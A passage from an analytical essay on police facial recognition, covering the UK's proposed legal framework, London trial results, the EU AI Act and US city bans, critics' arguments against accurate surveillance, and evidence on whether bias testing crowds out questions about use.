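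Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the case. It is unclear whether he has received permission.

### The government's plan for a new law

The British government wants a law that would let police use facial recognition more widely. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) said existing law allowed the technology but did not give police enough confidence to use it "at significantly greater scale". It pointed out that a Croydon resident would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's documents to understand the cameras on the high street.

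In its response, published on 4 November 2026 as the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government promises specific legal powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and an independent oversight body to enforce them. The Home Office's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gives the main conditions. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports another, on scientific evaluation.

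| Proposed condition | Type | Existing way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Performance | NPL's error rates and significance tests |
| Proper evaluation, sound science and continuing review | Performance | Partly NPL's tests |
| Use only when officers believe wanted people could be present | Purpose | The force's own records |
| Proportionate use | Purpose | The authorizing officer's judgement |

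The oversight body could enforce both types of condition. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, a much stronger power than NPL has. A new code of practice would give details that the announcement lacks.

The plan goes well beyond accuracy, but its performance conditions are much closer to being usable than the others. NPL already has volunteers' photographs, street footage and a definition of a fair result for testing performance, while nobody has yet published a comparable standard for proportionality.

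William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, raised this problem when he responded on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan as an important step towards legislation. But he asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be, who would decide whether each use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough resources. He also described live facial recognition as intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, a more serious view of its effects than the Court of Appeal took in Bridges.

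The condition about wanted people could turn out to be weak, because police watchlists are so long that officers could truthfully say wanted people "could be present" on almost any busy street. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists contained between about 10,000 and 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024. In the first eight months of 2024, about 2.1% of its alerts were false, and there was one false alert per 33,435 faces. These figures imply about one alert per 700 faces, nearly all of them correct, so police could expect about seven alerts at a site where 5,000 people walk past.

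A stricter version would require a reason to expect particular people at a particular place. Bridges's lawyers had proposed a similar test, a "real probability" that the people police sought would be there. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, asked in its consultation response for reasonable suspicion tied to the specific deployment and a purpose limited to preventing or detecting serious harm. JUSTICE would also exclude conduct that is criminal only because it breaches a local council's order. Police would miss some arrests under such rules, because they could no longer put cameras on a busy street and wait to see who came past.

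The Home Office's evidence for the benefits consists mainly of arrests and crime figures. Fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime there fell 10.5% compared with the previous year, but this is weaker evidence because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

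Another of its examples shows why purpose should be considered separately from accuracy. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their legal restrictions. If the software identified all 86 correctly, an accuracy test would count 86 successes. Many people would support stopping the other 79, given the risk to the public, but NPL's results cannot help decide whether police should have done so, because that depends on who should be on the watchlist.

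The announcement also presents a test result as reassurance. It says the new software for retrospective searches has been "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". This is a stronger claim than NPL's finding that Idemia's algorithm made no errors on clear photographs within a range of thresholds. Forces can adopt the new software from 2027, so the old software, with its known disparities, was probably still in wide use when the announcement appeared. The government has invested £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Webster expects the Police Reform Bill to contain the detailed rules, but the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he made his statement.

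### Rules that do not depend on a score

Some American cities restricted facial recognition regardless of its accuracy, so better test results would not make a banned use legal. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using it, and Oakland and Boston followed. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops.

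The bans also have gaps. San Francisco's does not cover federal agencies, and Boston's lets police use evidence from a search that another agency ran without being asked. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run searches at least five times since the ban, apparently without getting a match. An accuracy test would not have revealed these requests.

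Cities can also reverse a ban. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. But to lift a ban, elected officials have to defend the uses they want to permit, whereas under a rule based only on performance, an engineer can open the way to deployment by improving the software.

The European Union's AI Act uses a prohibition with exceptions. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

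- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police searches must also target specific people, and police generally need prior authorization from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but must request it within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to allow these exceptions and must pass a national law to do so.

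London's rules differ considerably from the EU's. Theft can put someone on a Metropolitan Police watchlist for a crime hotspot, but ordinary theft is not on the EU's list of serious crimes. In London, a police officer authorizes the deployment. A French or German force could not avoid the EU's limits by showing that its software had no errors or demographic differentials.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for remote biometric identification, to meet standards for accuracy and data quality. These requirements take effect later than the ban. A system must meet them even when police use it for a permitted purpose, and meeting them does not expand the list of permitted purposes. The exceptions to the ban still leave room for disagreement. Governments may interpret a "genuine" terrorist threat broadly, and the protection then depends on how closely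 the judge or independent authority examines each request.

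## What an accurate and unbiased system can still be used for

Limits on what facial recognition may be used for, such as the EU's, are needed because even a system that makes no mistakes can be dangerous. Since at least 2017, critics have argued that a system that recognised everybody equally well could do more harm than a faulty one.

### Changing the watchlist

The number of listed people a live system finds depends on three quantities:

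people found = people scanned × share of them on the watchlist × TPIR.

Testers measure the last of these, the true positive identification rate (TPIR). The operator largely determines the other two by choosing where to put the cameras and whose photographs to load.

Suppose police scan 20,000 people in a shopping street, and 10 of them are on a watchlist of robbery suspects. On another day they scan 20,000 people at a demonstration, and 600 of them are on an equally long watchlist of people who attended an earlier protest.

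| Watchlist | Listed people who pass | Found at 70% TPIR | Found at 90% TPIR | False alerts at 0.1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery suspects | 10 | 7 | 9 | About 20 |
| Earlier protesters | 600 | 420 | 540 | About 19 |

The same test report applies whether police use face recognition software to find suspects or protesters, because the software compares templates, and a template holds no information about why someone is on the watchlist. The results could differ if the protesters' photographs were worse than the suspects', but police with access to driving licence photographs could avoid that problem.

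Raising TPIR from 70% to 90% finds two more suspects in the shopping street but 120 more protesters at the demonstration, because people on the second list gather in one place. For the same reason, about 97% of alerts at the demonstration are correct at 90% TPIR, compared with about 30% in the shopping street. False alerts are a serious nuisance for police looking for a few suspects in a large crowd, but they would hardly hinder an agency tracking a political movement.

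This example shows that we cannot tell a good use from a bad one by error rates, but it does not show that the bad use will happen or that nobody should run the system. A telephone directory is as accurate for a burglar as for any other reader, and that alone does not justify restricting it. Critics likewise need a further premise to justify restricting accurate facial recognition, and they have offered several.

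### Who benefits from better recognition

Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, questioned the aim of making the software work on Black faces six months before *Gender Shades* appeared. Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, sympathised with Buolamwini's campaign against biased code but asked whose interests reliable recognition of Black people would serve. Police in Baltimore had already used the technology to identify people in the unrest after Freddie Gray died in police custody. Hassein also assumes that the people who control facial recognition at any significant scale will mostly be oppressors of Black people. If so, software that fails to recognise Black faces gives Black people some temporary protection.

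In The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, Samudzi rejects the common argument that better software would mean fewer wrongful arrests. American police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description", Samudzi argues, and the prison system does not exist mainly to catch the right person. More precise software will not make an institution fairer if that institution does not care about individual guilt, so Samudzi calls better accuracy "at best, a pyrrhic victory".

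Samudzi also gives a historical example in which correcting a technical bias helped a government run a racist system. Early colour film was calibrated for light skin and showed dark skin badly. South Africa's apartheid government photographed Black people with a Polaroid camera whose flash was 42% stronger, to make up for the extra light that dark skin absorbs. The government put the pictures in the passbooks it used to control Black people's movements.

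Both writers are right that being easier to recognise is not always a benefit, but their argument works best when the software's mistake is to miss people. NIST's 2019 study found that the larger racial gap was in false matches, and that in US mugshots Black people were among those the software missed least. Software with this pattern of errors finds the Black people police are looking for and also flags innocent ones, so its errors don't hide Black people from the police.

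Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2018, make a broader case against the focus on bias. They have three objections:

- Bias is a social problem, and treating it as a computational one hides its causes.
- Success can be harmful. Engineers who make a system work equally well on women of colour are helping to perfect an instrument of surveillance.
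- The effort to solve bias draws attention away from the question "Should we be building these systems at all?"

They add that admitting to bias can suit a company because it makes the problem look smaller, and each improvement in fairness then counts as progress towards a deployment that everyone treats as inevitable. The objection about harmful success assumes only that some uses of an accurate system are bad. The objection about attention also assumes that people who work on bias, or read about it, would otherwise have spent more effort on whether to build the system.

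Some people who measure bias share these worries. The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, warns that face surveillance's risks to civil liberties "increase as the technology becomes more accurate".

### The case for a ban

In August 2018, Hartzog and Selinger called facial recognition "a menace disguised as a gift" in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. The benefits they describe include finding missing people and catching criminals. They wanted a total ban because a combination of features sets faces apart from other ways of identifying people. A face is hard to hide or change, governments already hold databases that link faces to names, and cameras are cheap and widespread.

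*The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) compares faces with fingerprints. Police normally need physical contact to take someone's fingerprints, but they can photograph a crowd from far away without anyone noticing. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs, compared with 145 million fingerprint records.

Selinger and Hartzog also discuss errors and racial bias at length, but they say that problems would remain if the software were 100% accurate. They think accurate software might even be more dangerous, because people in power would find it irresistible and use it more often. Like the ACLU, they warn that this could keep people from protesting or worshipping. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match, said that even if the technology became accurate, he did not want police coming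 to his daughters' door because a camera had recorded them "at a protest the government didn't like".

A ban is justified only if weaker rules would fail, and Selinger and Hartzog argue that they would. They point out that US courts have done little to limit government use of facial recognition and that Congress has not restricted it at all. In a later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even harmless uses make the technology seem normal and so prepare the way for harmful ones. On this view, even a passport gate that works well makes harmful uses easier to introduce.

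Stark (2019), then a researcher at Microsoft, makes the most far-reaching claim in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, which compares facial recognition to plutonium. Plutonium is so toxic that governments allow only a few specialised uses under tight control. For facial recognition, a device that helps blind people might qualify, but police use and entertainment apps would not.

The comparison depends on the harm being part of how the technology works. Facial recognition attaches numbers to human faces, then compares and ranks them. Stark argues that racist administrations have long sorted people in the same way, and that the method would remain "irredeemably discriminatory" even with "technical perfection". No audit could resolve this objection, because the objection is to the measurement itself.

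Stark's premise is persuasive for software that labels people by ethnicity, but much weaker for a passport gate, where the software checks whether a traveller matches one photograph and need not assign anyone to a race. Stark would reply that turning a face into numbers cannot be separated from classifying it, but a similarity score between two pictures of the same person does not rank that person below anyone else. The comparison to plutonium also makes control look easier than it is. Plutonium is scarce and hard to produce, whereas hundreds of developers have submitted face recognition algorithms to NIST.

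### A fair system for killing the elderly

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the argument as satire. It imitates a research report about a company that uses an algorithm to find people over 60 with few friends, collects them with drones and turns them into food. In the report, researchers audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, three standards that were popular in AI ethics research.

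The audit begins with 900 photographs and finds that the algorithm is biased. Among people who are not transgender, it selects 44.6% of white men but only 11.2% of African-American women, and it selects an even smaller share of transgender people. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the neglected groups. The selection rate is then between 41% and 57% for every combination of race and gender.

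The rate for white men has not changed, so the engineers achieved equality by selecting more of everybody else. Averaged across the 30 groups in the paper's tables, the rate rises from about 9% to about 50%. If the groups are of equal size, the system now kills more than five times as many people, even though it is much better by the audit's standard.

For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them a different elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the data behind its decision.

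Near the end, Keyes and colleagues anticipate the objection that their audit treats every moral problem as a fault in data or design, and so never considers that killing old people might be wrong in principle. They also raise the charge that by working with the company they legitimised it "with the stamp of scientific approval". This charge depends on a further premise, that auditors who test a system carefully lend respectability to the whole project, including the parts nobody tested.

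The satire shows that a fair, accountable and transparent system can still be unacceptable. It cannot show that police facial recognition is unacceptable, because it uses a purpose that no reader would defend, whereas many people would defend using cameras to find a rapist. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), satirizes language models trained to reflect the values of different communities. The fictional company certifies its models with a benchmark that "does not measure moral correctness" but is widely used.

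### Uyghurs, immigrants and protesters

China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the western region of Xinjiang, is close to the critics' worst case. *The New York Times* reported in April 2019 that Chinese police were using cameras that picked out Uyghurs by their appearance and recorded their movements. In the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia, the software ran 500,000 checks in one month on whether people were Uyghurs. These checks classify people by ethnicity rather than identify individuals, but police can use the two methods together.

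Megvii, one of the companies involved in developing such software, makes Face++, one of the three services that *Gender Shades* tested for bias. In 2018 the telecommunications company Huawei tested Megvii's software on its own video system, and one of the functions that passed was an alert for Uyghur faces. The research firm IPVM and *The Washington Post* revealed the test report in December 2020. Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world, while Megvii denied that it designed its systems to target ethnic groups. If police did use such an alert, reducing its error rate would help them track more Uyghurs.

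American immigration agents have an app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) described Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as using border technology on protesters and activists as well as migrants. This resembles the change of watchlist in the example above, except that an agent chooses whom to scan and the database already contains many people.

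More officers may soon have such a tool. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status. The records may also be shared more widely than the person scanned would expect. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, describes court records from Maine showing that ICE's data on its subjects can reach the officers who screen travellers at the border.

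Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) objects in its headline that the technology is unproven. ICE could answer that objection with a good test result, but the result would not help decide whether a local police officer should be able to check the immigration status of anyone they meet, or whether agents should learn the names of people who protest against them. People will count a correct match as a success or a harm depending on whether they support the government's deportation policy.

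Britain's Home Office tried live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, the system scanned about 7,500 faces over eight deployments, using watchlists of up to 4,868 people. It produced no false alerts, well within the trial's target of no more than one per 1,000 faces. The trial led to two interventions and one arrest or similar outcome.

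The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the length of each watchlist, the threshold, the number of alerts and the rate of incorrect alerts. It does not show who was on the lists or why. A list of people smugglers and a list of people who had overstayed a visa could produce identical rows, although many people would accept the first and object to the second. In October 2026 the Home Office followed this trial at one port with a policy on immigration enforcement, where the choice of list matters far more.

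### The London rail trial

Even people who agree on a purpose need to know whether the cameras achieve it. In a laboratory test, testers ask every volunteer on the watchlist to walk past the cameras. A high true positive identification rate (TPIR) therefore cannot show how many wanted people will walk past a real camera, or whether catching them reduces crime.

British Transport Police ran a trial of facial recognition at London stations from February to July 2026. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments, at a cost of £320,786 for equipment and staff. The system produced one alert, which was false. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that no arrests came directly from facial recognition.

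The trial's false alert rate was one in more than 500,000 people, far below the national guideline of one in 1,000. A police force that reported only this figure could present the trial as a success, although the cameras had found nobody.

The system may have found nobody because hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or because it missed those who did. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes the force as saying that it set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people, which would also lower TPIR and make the system miss more people on the list. But the watchlist covered serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, so few passers-by may have been on it. If TPIR was 80%, finding nobody among 500,000 passers-by suggests that at most seven or eight per million were on the list.

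The 173 arrests in Croydon, by contrast, came from about 470,000 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At that rate, the station cameras would have led to more than 180 arrests. The comparison is rough because the forces used different watchlists and settings, but a difference this large shows that a laboratory score is a poor guide to results on the street.

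A watchlist restricted to serious offenders protects the public better against misuse but gives the police fewer people to find. A force that wants better figures can add people wanted for minor offences, and the change would not show up in any accuracy test.

The cameras might have other benefits, such as deterring offenders. Officers at the station deployments made 13 arrests without a face match, and the force says crime fell during the operations. It attributes the fall to the wider police activity and the extra officers, which is a fair reading, since officers without cameras might have had the same effect. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, told reporters that "we know the technology works" but that success depends on the setting. Deterring thieves is enough for a shop, but not for police who are trying to catch people.

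British Transport Police extended its live facial recognition trial before it had found anyone. *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, published on 10 August 2026, announced that deployments would continue until November and begin at Victoria Underground station the next day. An extension is hard to justify unless the force has said what result would make it stop, although running the trial for longer could help it learn how the technology performs on the railway. Separately, the Metropolitan Police plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

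The extension also complicates Selinger and Hartzog's prediction that accurate systems would spread because powerful people would find them irresistible. Police expanded a system that had found no wanted people, so something other than proven usefulness must have made it attractive.

### Replies to the critics

Supporters of facial recognition can use the same reasoning as the critics, since software that finds more protesters also finds more violent offenders. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after live deployments in the year to September 2025, and that more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. One arrest in the Croydon pilot led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender.

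These results are strong evidence against Stark's premise that police use has little to offer to offset its risks. They also weaken Selinger and Hartzog's claim that there is "no future" in which society is better off with facial recognition. Supporting that claim requires comparing benefits and harms, which Selinger and Hartzog do not do. The results do not affect the watchlist example, because the benefits of a watchlist depend on who is on it just as much as the harms do.

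A ban would prevent some of these arrests, but not all of them, because police would have caught some of these people anyway. The 13 arrests at railway stations show that officers at a busy site find offenders without the software's help. A ban would also stop police from using the cameras to look for missing people. These are real losses, and Hartzog and Selinger mention such benefits only as part of what makes the technology tempting. Measuring the loss would require comparing similar places with and without cameras. A ban with exceptions, like the EU's, still allows searches for missing people and for suspects in the most serious crimes.

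Many people who accept that accurate systems are dangerous think rules on watchlists can contain the danger. A law could forbid police from listing anyone for attending a protest and require an independent body to inspect the lists. If such rules worked, the premise that only a ban is enough would be false. Such rules have had some success in London, where the Metropolitan Police removed associates of wanted people from its watchlist categories after a legal challenge.

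Inspectors would need to see the names on each list and why each name is there. Sampson (2026), in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, argues that the more police can do with biometrics, the more they must assure the public about what they are not doing. But in the United States, almost none of the police agencies that told Garvie and colleagues they audited searches could show that the audits worked.

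Rules also depend on a government that is willing to keep them. They are a good answer to Selinger and Hartzog in a country with independent courts, but they don't protect Uyghurs, because the Chinese state chose what the system is used for. Hartzog's worry about normalisation falls between these cases, since a democratic government could build a large camera network under strict rules, and a later government could relax the rules and keep the cameras.

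The best answer to Hassein and Samudzi is that errors still matter. In the same year as its 962 arrests, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure the bias precisely, and the number also depends on where police put the cameras, but more accurate software would have spared some of these people a false accusation. It might also have helped the Tennessee woman jailed after a false match. Samudzi is right that the police in such cases ignored evidence of innocence, but the software had named the wrong person first, and a correct result would have been much more than a pyrrhic victory for that person.

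Powles and Nissenbaum can accept all of this. They agree that bias is real, but they ask whether to build a system, and fixing its errors doesn't answer that. Their claim that work on bias diverts people from this question is separate, because it is about what researchers, journalists and legislators actually pay attention to.

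## Whether testing for error crowds out questions about use

Powles and Nissenbaum's claim that work on bias diverts people from asking whether to build a system is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be false. It is a claim of crowding out, meaning that attention to one question reduces the attention people give to another. If testing for error crowds out questions about use, we should expect three things:

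- People pay less attention to what facial recognition is for as they pay more attention to its errors.
- Opposition to the technology weakens when error rates fall.
- Companies and public bodies improve only what somebody tests.

Even if questions about use have been crowded out, testing for error might not be the cause. There is a similar dispute about whether talk of human extinction from AI distracts people from the harms AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each supposed effect occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether the effect would distract anyone. For example, some critics think talk of extinction increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about extinction.

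The same problem arises with facial recognition. When police buy more of it, researchers have more reason to test it, so testing and deployment could rise together even if testing did not encourage deployment.

### What companies improved after an audit

The most direct evidence that companies put their effort into what audits test comes from *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), an audit by some of the researchers who had run the earlier ones. In October 2019, the researchers tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a smaller AI company. Their test set, CelebSET, contained ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

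Earlier public audits had covered gender classification by Microsoft and Amazon, and both companies had then released new versions. Clarifai had not faced such an audit. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the group each service handled best and the group it handled worst:

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
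| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each group had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap on gender comes from one photograph of a darker-skinned woman, while Clarifai's comes from about 76 photographs. On age, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points, and both did worst on darker-skinned women.

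Microsoft's and Amazon's greater resources can't fully explain these results. If the two companies were simply better at avoiding bias, their age gaps should also have been smaller than Clarifai's, but they were more than twice as large. Amazon's history also fits the idea that companies put effort into what gets tested. Nine months after auditors published a 31.4% error rate for its service on darker-skinned women, the service made almost no gender errors on CelebSET. The two tests used different photographs, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

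Raji and colleagues say only that audits may lead companies to fix just the disparities that auditors test in public. A comparison of three companies cannot prove this. Only one of them, Clarifai, had not been included in the earlier audits, so anything else particular to it, such as its training photographs, could explain its gap on gender. There is also no baseline, because nobody had run the three services on CelebSET before those audits.

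The tasks also differ in difficulty. Microsoft's service got only 74.09% of ages right, even though the researchers accepted any answer within eight years. It got 99.94% of genders right, which left no room for a large accuracy gap.

The age results have further problems. The researchers calculated each celebrity's age from the photograph's upload date, so an old picture could make a correct guess look wrong. Average ages ranged from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from those of race and gender. The age differences matter less for Amazon's gap, because the two groups involved, lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, had similar average ages of 39 and 37.

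A stronger study would randomly select companies for public audits and test every company, audited or not, before and after the audits on both audited and unaudited tasks.

Even on these results, companies do not improve only what somebody tests. Amazon's and Clarifai's gaps in finding faces were below one point, although the gender audits had not measured face detection. Companies can also respond to an audit by making the next one harder. By late 2019 IBM had removed facial recognition from its public service, and Kairos had put its own behind an expensive paywall.

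CelebSET compares one kind of error with another. It suggests that companies work on the errors auditors measure, but not that they would otherwise have worked on questions about use. An engineer who spends a month fixing a gender classifier would probably not have spent that month drafting rules for police watchlists.

Raji and colleagues raise a related worry, that audits can make a harmful task seem normal. Gender classification can harm transgender people even when it works as designed, and equal accuracy across groups may make it look acceptable. Audits could legitimize the technology in this way even if people discussed its uses as much as before.

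Public bodies also seem to focus more on what they can test. Essex Police commissioned two studies of its software's errors but does not routinely record the race of the people on its watchlists. Lawsuits can also draw attention to an issue, however. The Metropolitan Police narrowed its watchlist categories, which no test had examined, after two people sued.

### Attention in the news and in research

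Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that media in more than 40 countries had covered bias research. This coverage crowded out questions about surveillance only if surveillance received less attention than it would have without the bias research.

In *Recognize the bias?*, Shaikh and Moran (2022) analysed 451 articles about facial recognition from 23 US news outlets. Privacy and surveillance were among the main themes, alongside bias and the problems the technology might solve. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about ethical problems, while right-leaning ones wrote more about abuses by foreign governments and benefits such as help for police. AI companies were the largest source of information.

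News outlets can therefore cover both bias and surveillance. But Shaikh and Moran compared coverage by outlets' politics rather than by year, so their results can't show whether articles about bias replaced articles about surveillance.

Even a trend over time could mislead. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about facial recognition one year and 300 the next. If the number that discuss surveillance more than doubles, from 40 to 90, their share still falls from 40% to 30%.

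Leading critics kept raising questions about use while bias was in the news. In January 2019, six months after the ACLU matched members of Congress with mugshots, Route Fifty's *Survey* (2019) quoted the group's website as calling general, suspicionless surveillance "the biggest danger".

Academic research offers slightly more evidence of crowding out. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), which studied papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, argues that the field still largely neglects who holds power over AI systems. But testing for error may not be the cause, since fairness researchers might never have studied power anyway.

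Work on fairness can also lead researchers to ask about use. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of fairness research, found seven humanities studies that argue some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. On this view, fairness includes the question of whether to develop a technology.

An experiment could test for crowding out directly by showing some people news about biased facial recognition and measuring whether they then worry less about surveillance. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest one is about the dispute over AI and extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophes, some read about present harms or benefits, and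 a control group read none.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher than the control group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

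These results make it less likely that news about bias stops readers from worrying about surveillance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they reveal little about organizations, where one concern could still displace another in funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Unlike a reader, a regulator with ten staff has to choose which concern they work on. To test for this displacement, researchers would need to compare how much money and staff time public bodies spent on checking systems for error and on questioning their purpose, before and after the bias findings.

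According to the British Home Office, its consultation asked when police should use facial recognition and what safeguards should apply, and the department also sought the views of under-represented groups. But even a wide consultation does not guarantee that the department will devote many resources to answering these questions.

### Public support when accuracy rises

Surveys do suggest that opposition weakens as accuracy rises. Castro, in *Survey*, reports a December 2018 poll of 3,151 American internet users by the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF. The poll asked whether police should be able to use facial recognition to help find suspects at three levels of accuracy:

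| Stated accuracy | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 47% | 25% |
| 100% | 59% | 16% |

Opposition halved between the lowest and highest accuracy figures, but about one person in six still objected to software that never makes a mistake. The questionnaire had no questions about bias, and it listed its questions in order of rising accuracy, which may have encouraged people to increase their support with each one.

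Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, avoided the problem of question order by giving different people different information. In January 2023, 608 American adults each read one of three short descriptions of facial recognition software, chosen at random. All three were true but selective. One said the software was highly accurate on good photographs and that NIST had confirmed its improvement. The other two said it had trouble with poor photographs and particular problems with women and ethnic minorities, and that NIST had found continuing problems with either false positives or false negatives.

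People who read the favourable description were more comfortable with all five uses in the survey, which included identifying a car thief and scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants. But the description explained only about 2% to 3% of the variation in comfort. Most people who read about the errors were still comfortable with most of the uses.

Purpose seems to matter more to people than accuracy. In an earlier survey, Kugler asked how comfortable people were with live searches for different purposes, and the purpose explained about 17% of the variation in their answers. The comparison with accuracy is rough, because each person in that survey rated several purposes, which makes differences between purposes easier to detect.

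Neither survey isolates crowding out. Kugler's unfavourable descriptions combined low accuracy with bias, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. It also did not measure whether reading about errors changed how much people thought about surveillance. Some fall in opposition is reasonable, because some people object only to errors. Crowding out would mean that people who had reason to object to the use itself stopped objecting, or never considered the use at all.

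British survey results do not suggest that bias has displaced other worries. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, carried out in January 2025. Of these, 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Respondents chose their concerns from a list that included these:

| Concern | Share who chose it |
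|---|---|
| Misuse or hacking | 68% |
| False identification of suspects | 49% |
| Lack of control over what data police can collect | 46% |
| Bias | 20% |
| Unreliable or inaccurate technology | 19% |

If talk of bias had pushed other worries aside, we would expect bias to rank higher and misuse lower. But the most popular answer combines two different fears, and someone who worries that criminals will hack a police database may not mind police scanning a protest. Only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology, so most had probably not followed the debate over bias. The survey also took place eleven months before the government published the results on bias in the Police National Database.

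People can believe facial recognition is biased and still object to it mainly for other reasons. In research published by the ICO, 49% of respondents thought the technology might work less well for some demographic groups. But the strongest predictors of discomfort were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and police relying too much on it.

### How bias findings may have helped limit surveillance

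There is a good case that testing for error prompted questions about use rather than crowding them out. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) includes audits among the ways to resist surveillance technology. The audits drew attention to the harm it could do and put pressure on companies that sold it to police. Several of these companies stopped such sales in June 2020, which Smart attributes to pressure from researchers, protesters and the companies' own employees.

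Baker rejects the charge of bias but agrees that it helped drive large companies out of the market. Both sides may exaggerate its effect, since critics would like credit for the withdrawals and defenders would like to blame the critics for them. Still, it is hard to argue that the bias findings only helped the technology spread.

The timing of the bans also counts against strong crowding out. San Francisco and Oakland banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, when the findings about bias were prominent and NIST was about to publish more. If attention to error had largely crowded out other objections, limits that apply even to error-free software should have been hard to win that year.

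The audits may not have caused the bans, though. Raji and colleagues credit the bans to coordinated campaigns such as the ACLU's Community Control Over Police Surveillance, which concerned surveillance in general. The cities might have passed them even if there had been no evidence of bias.

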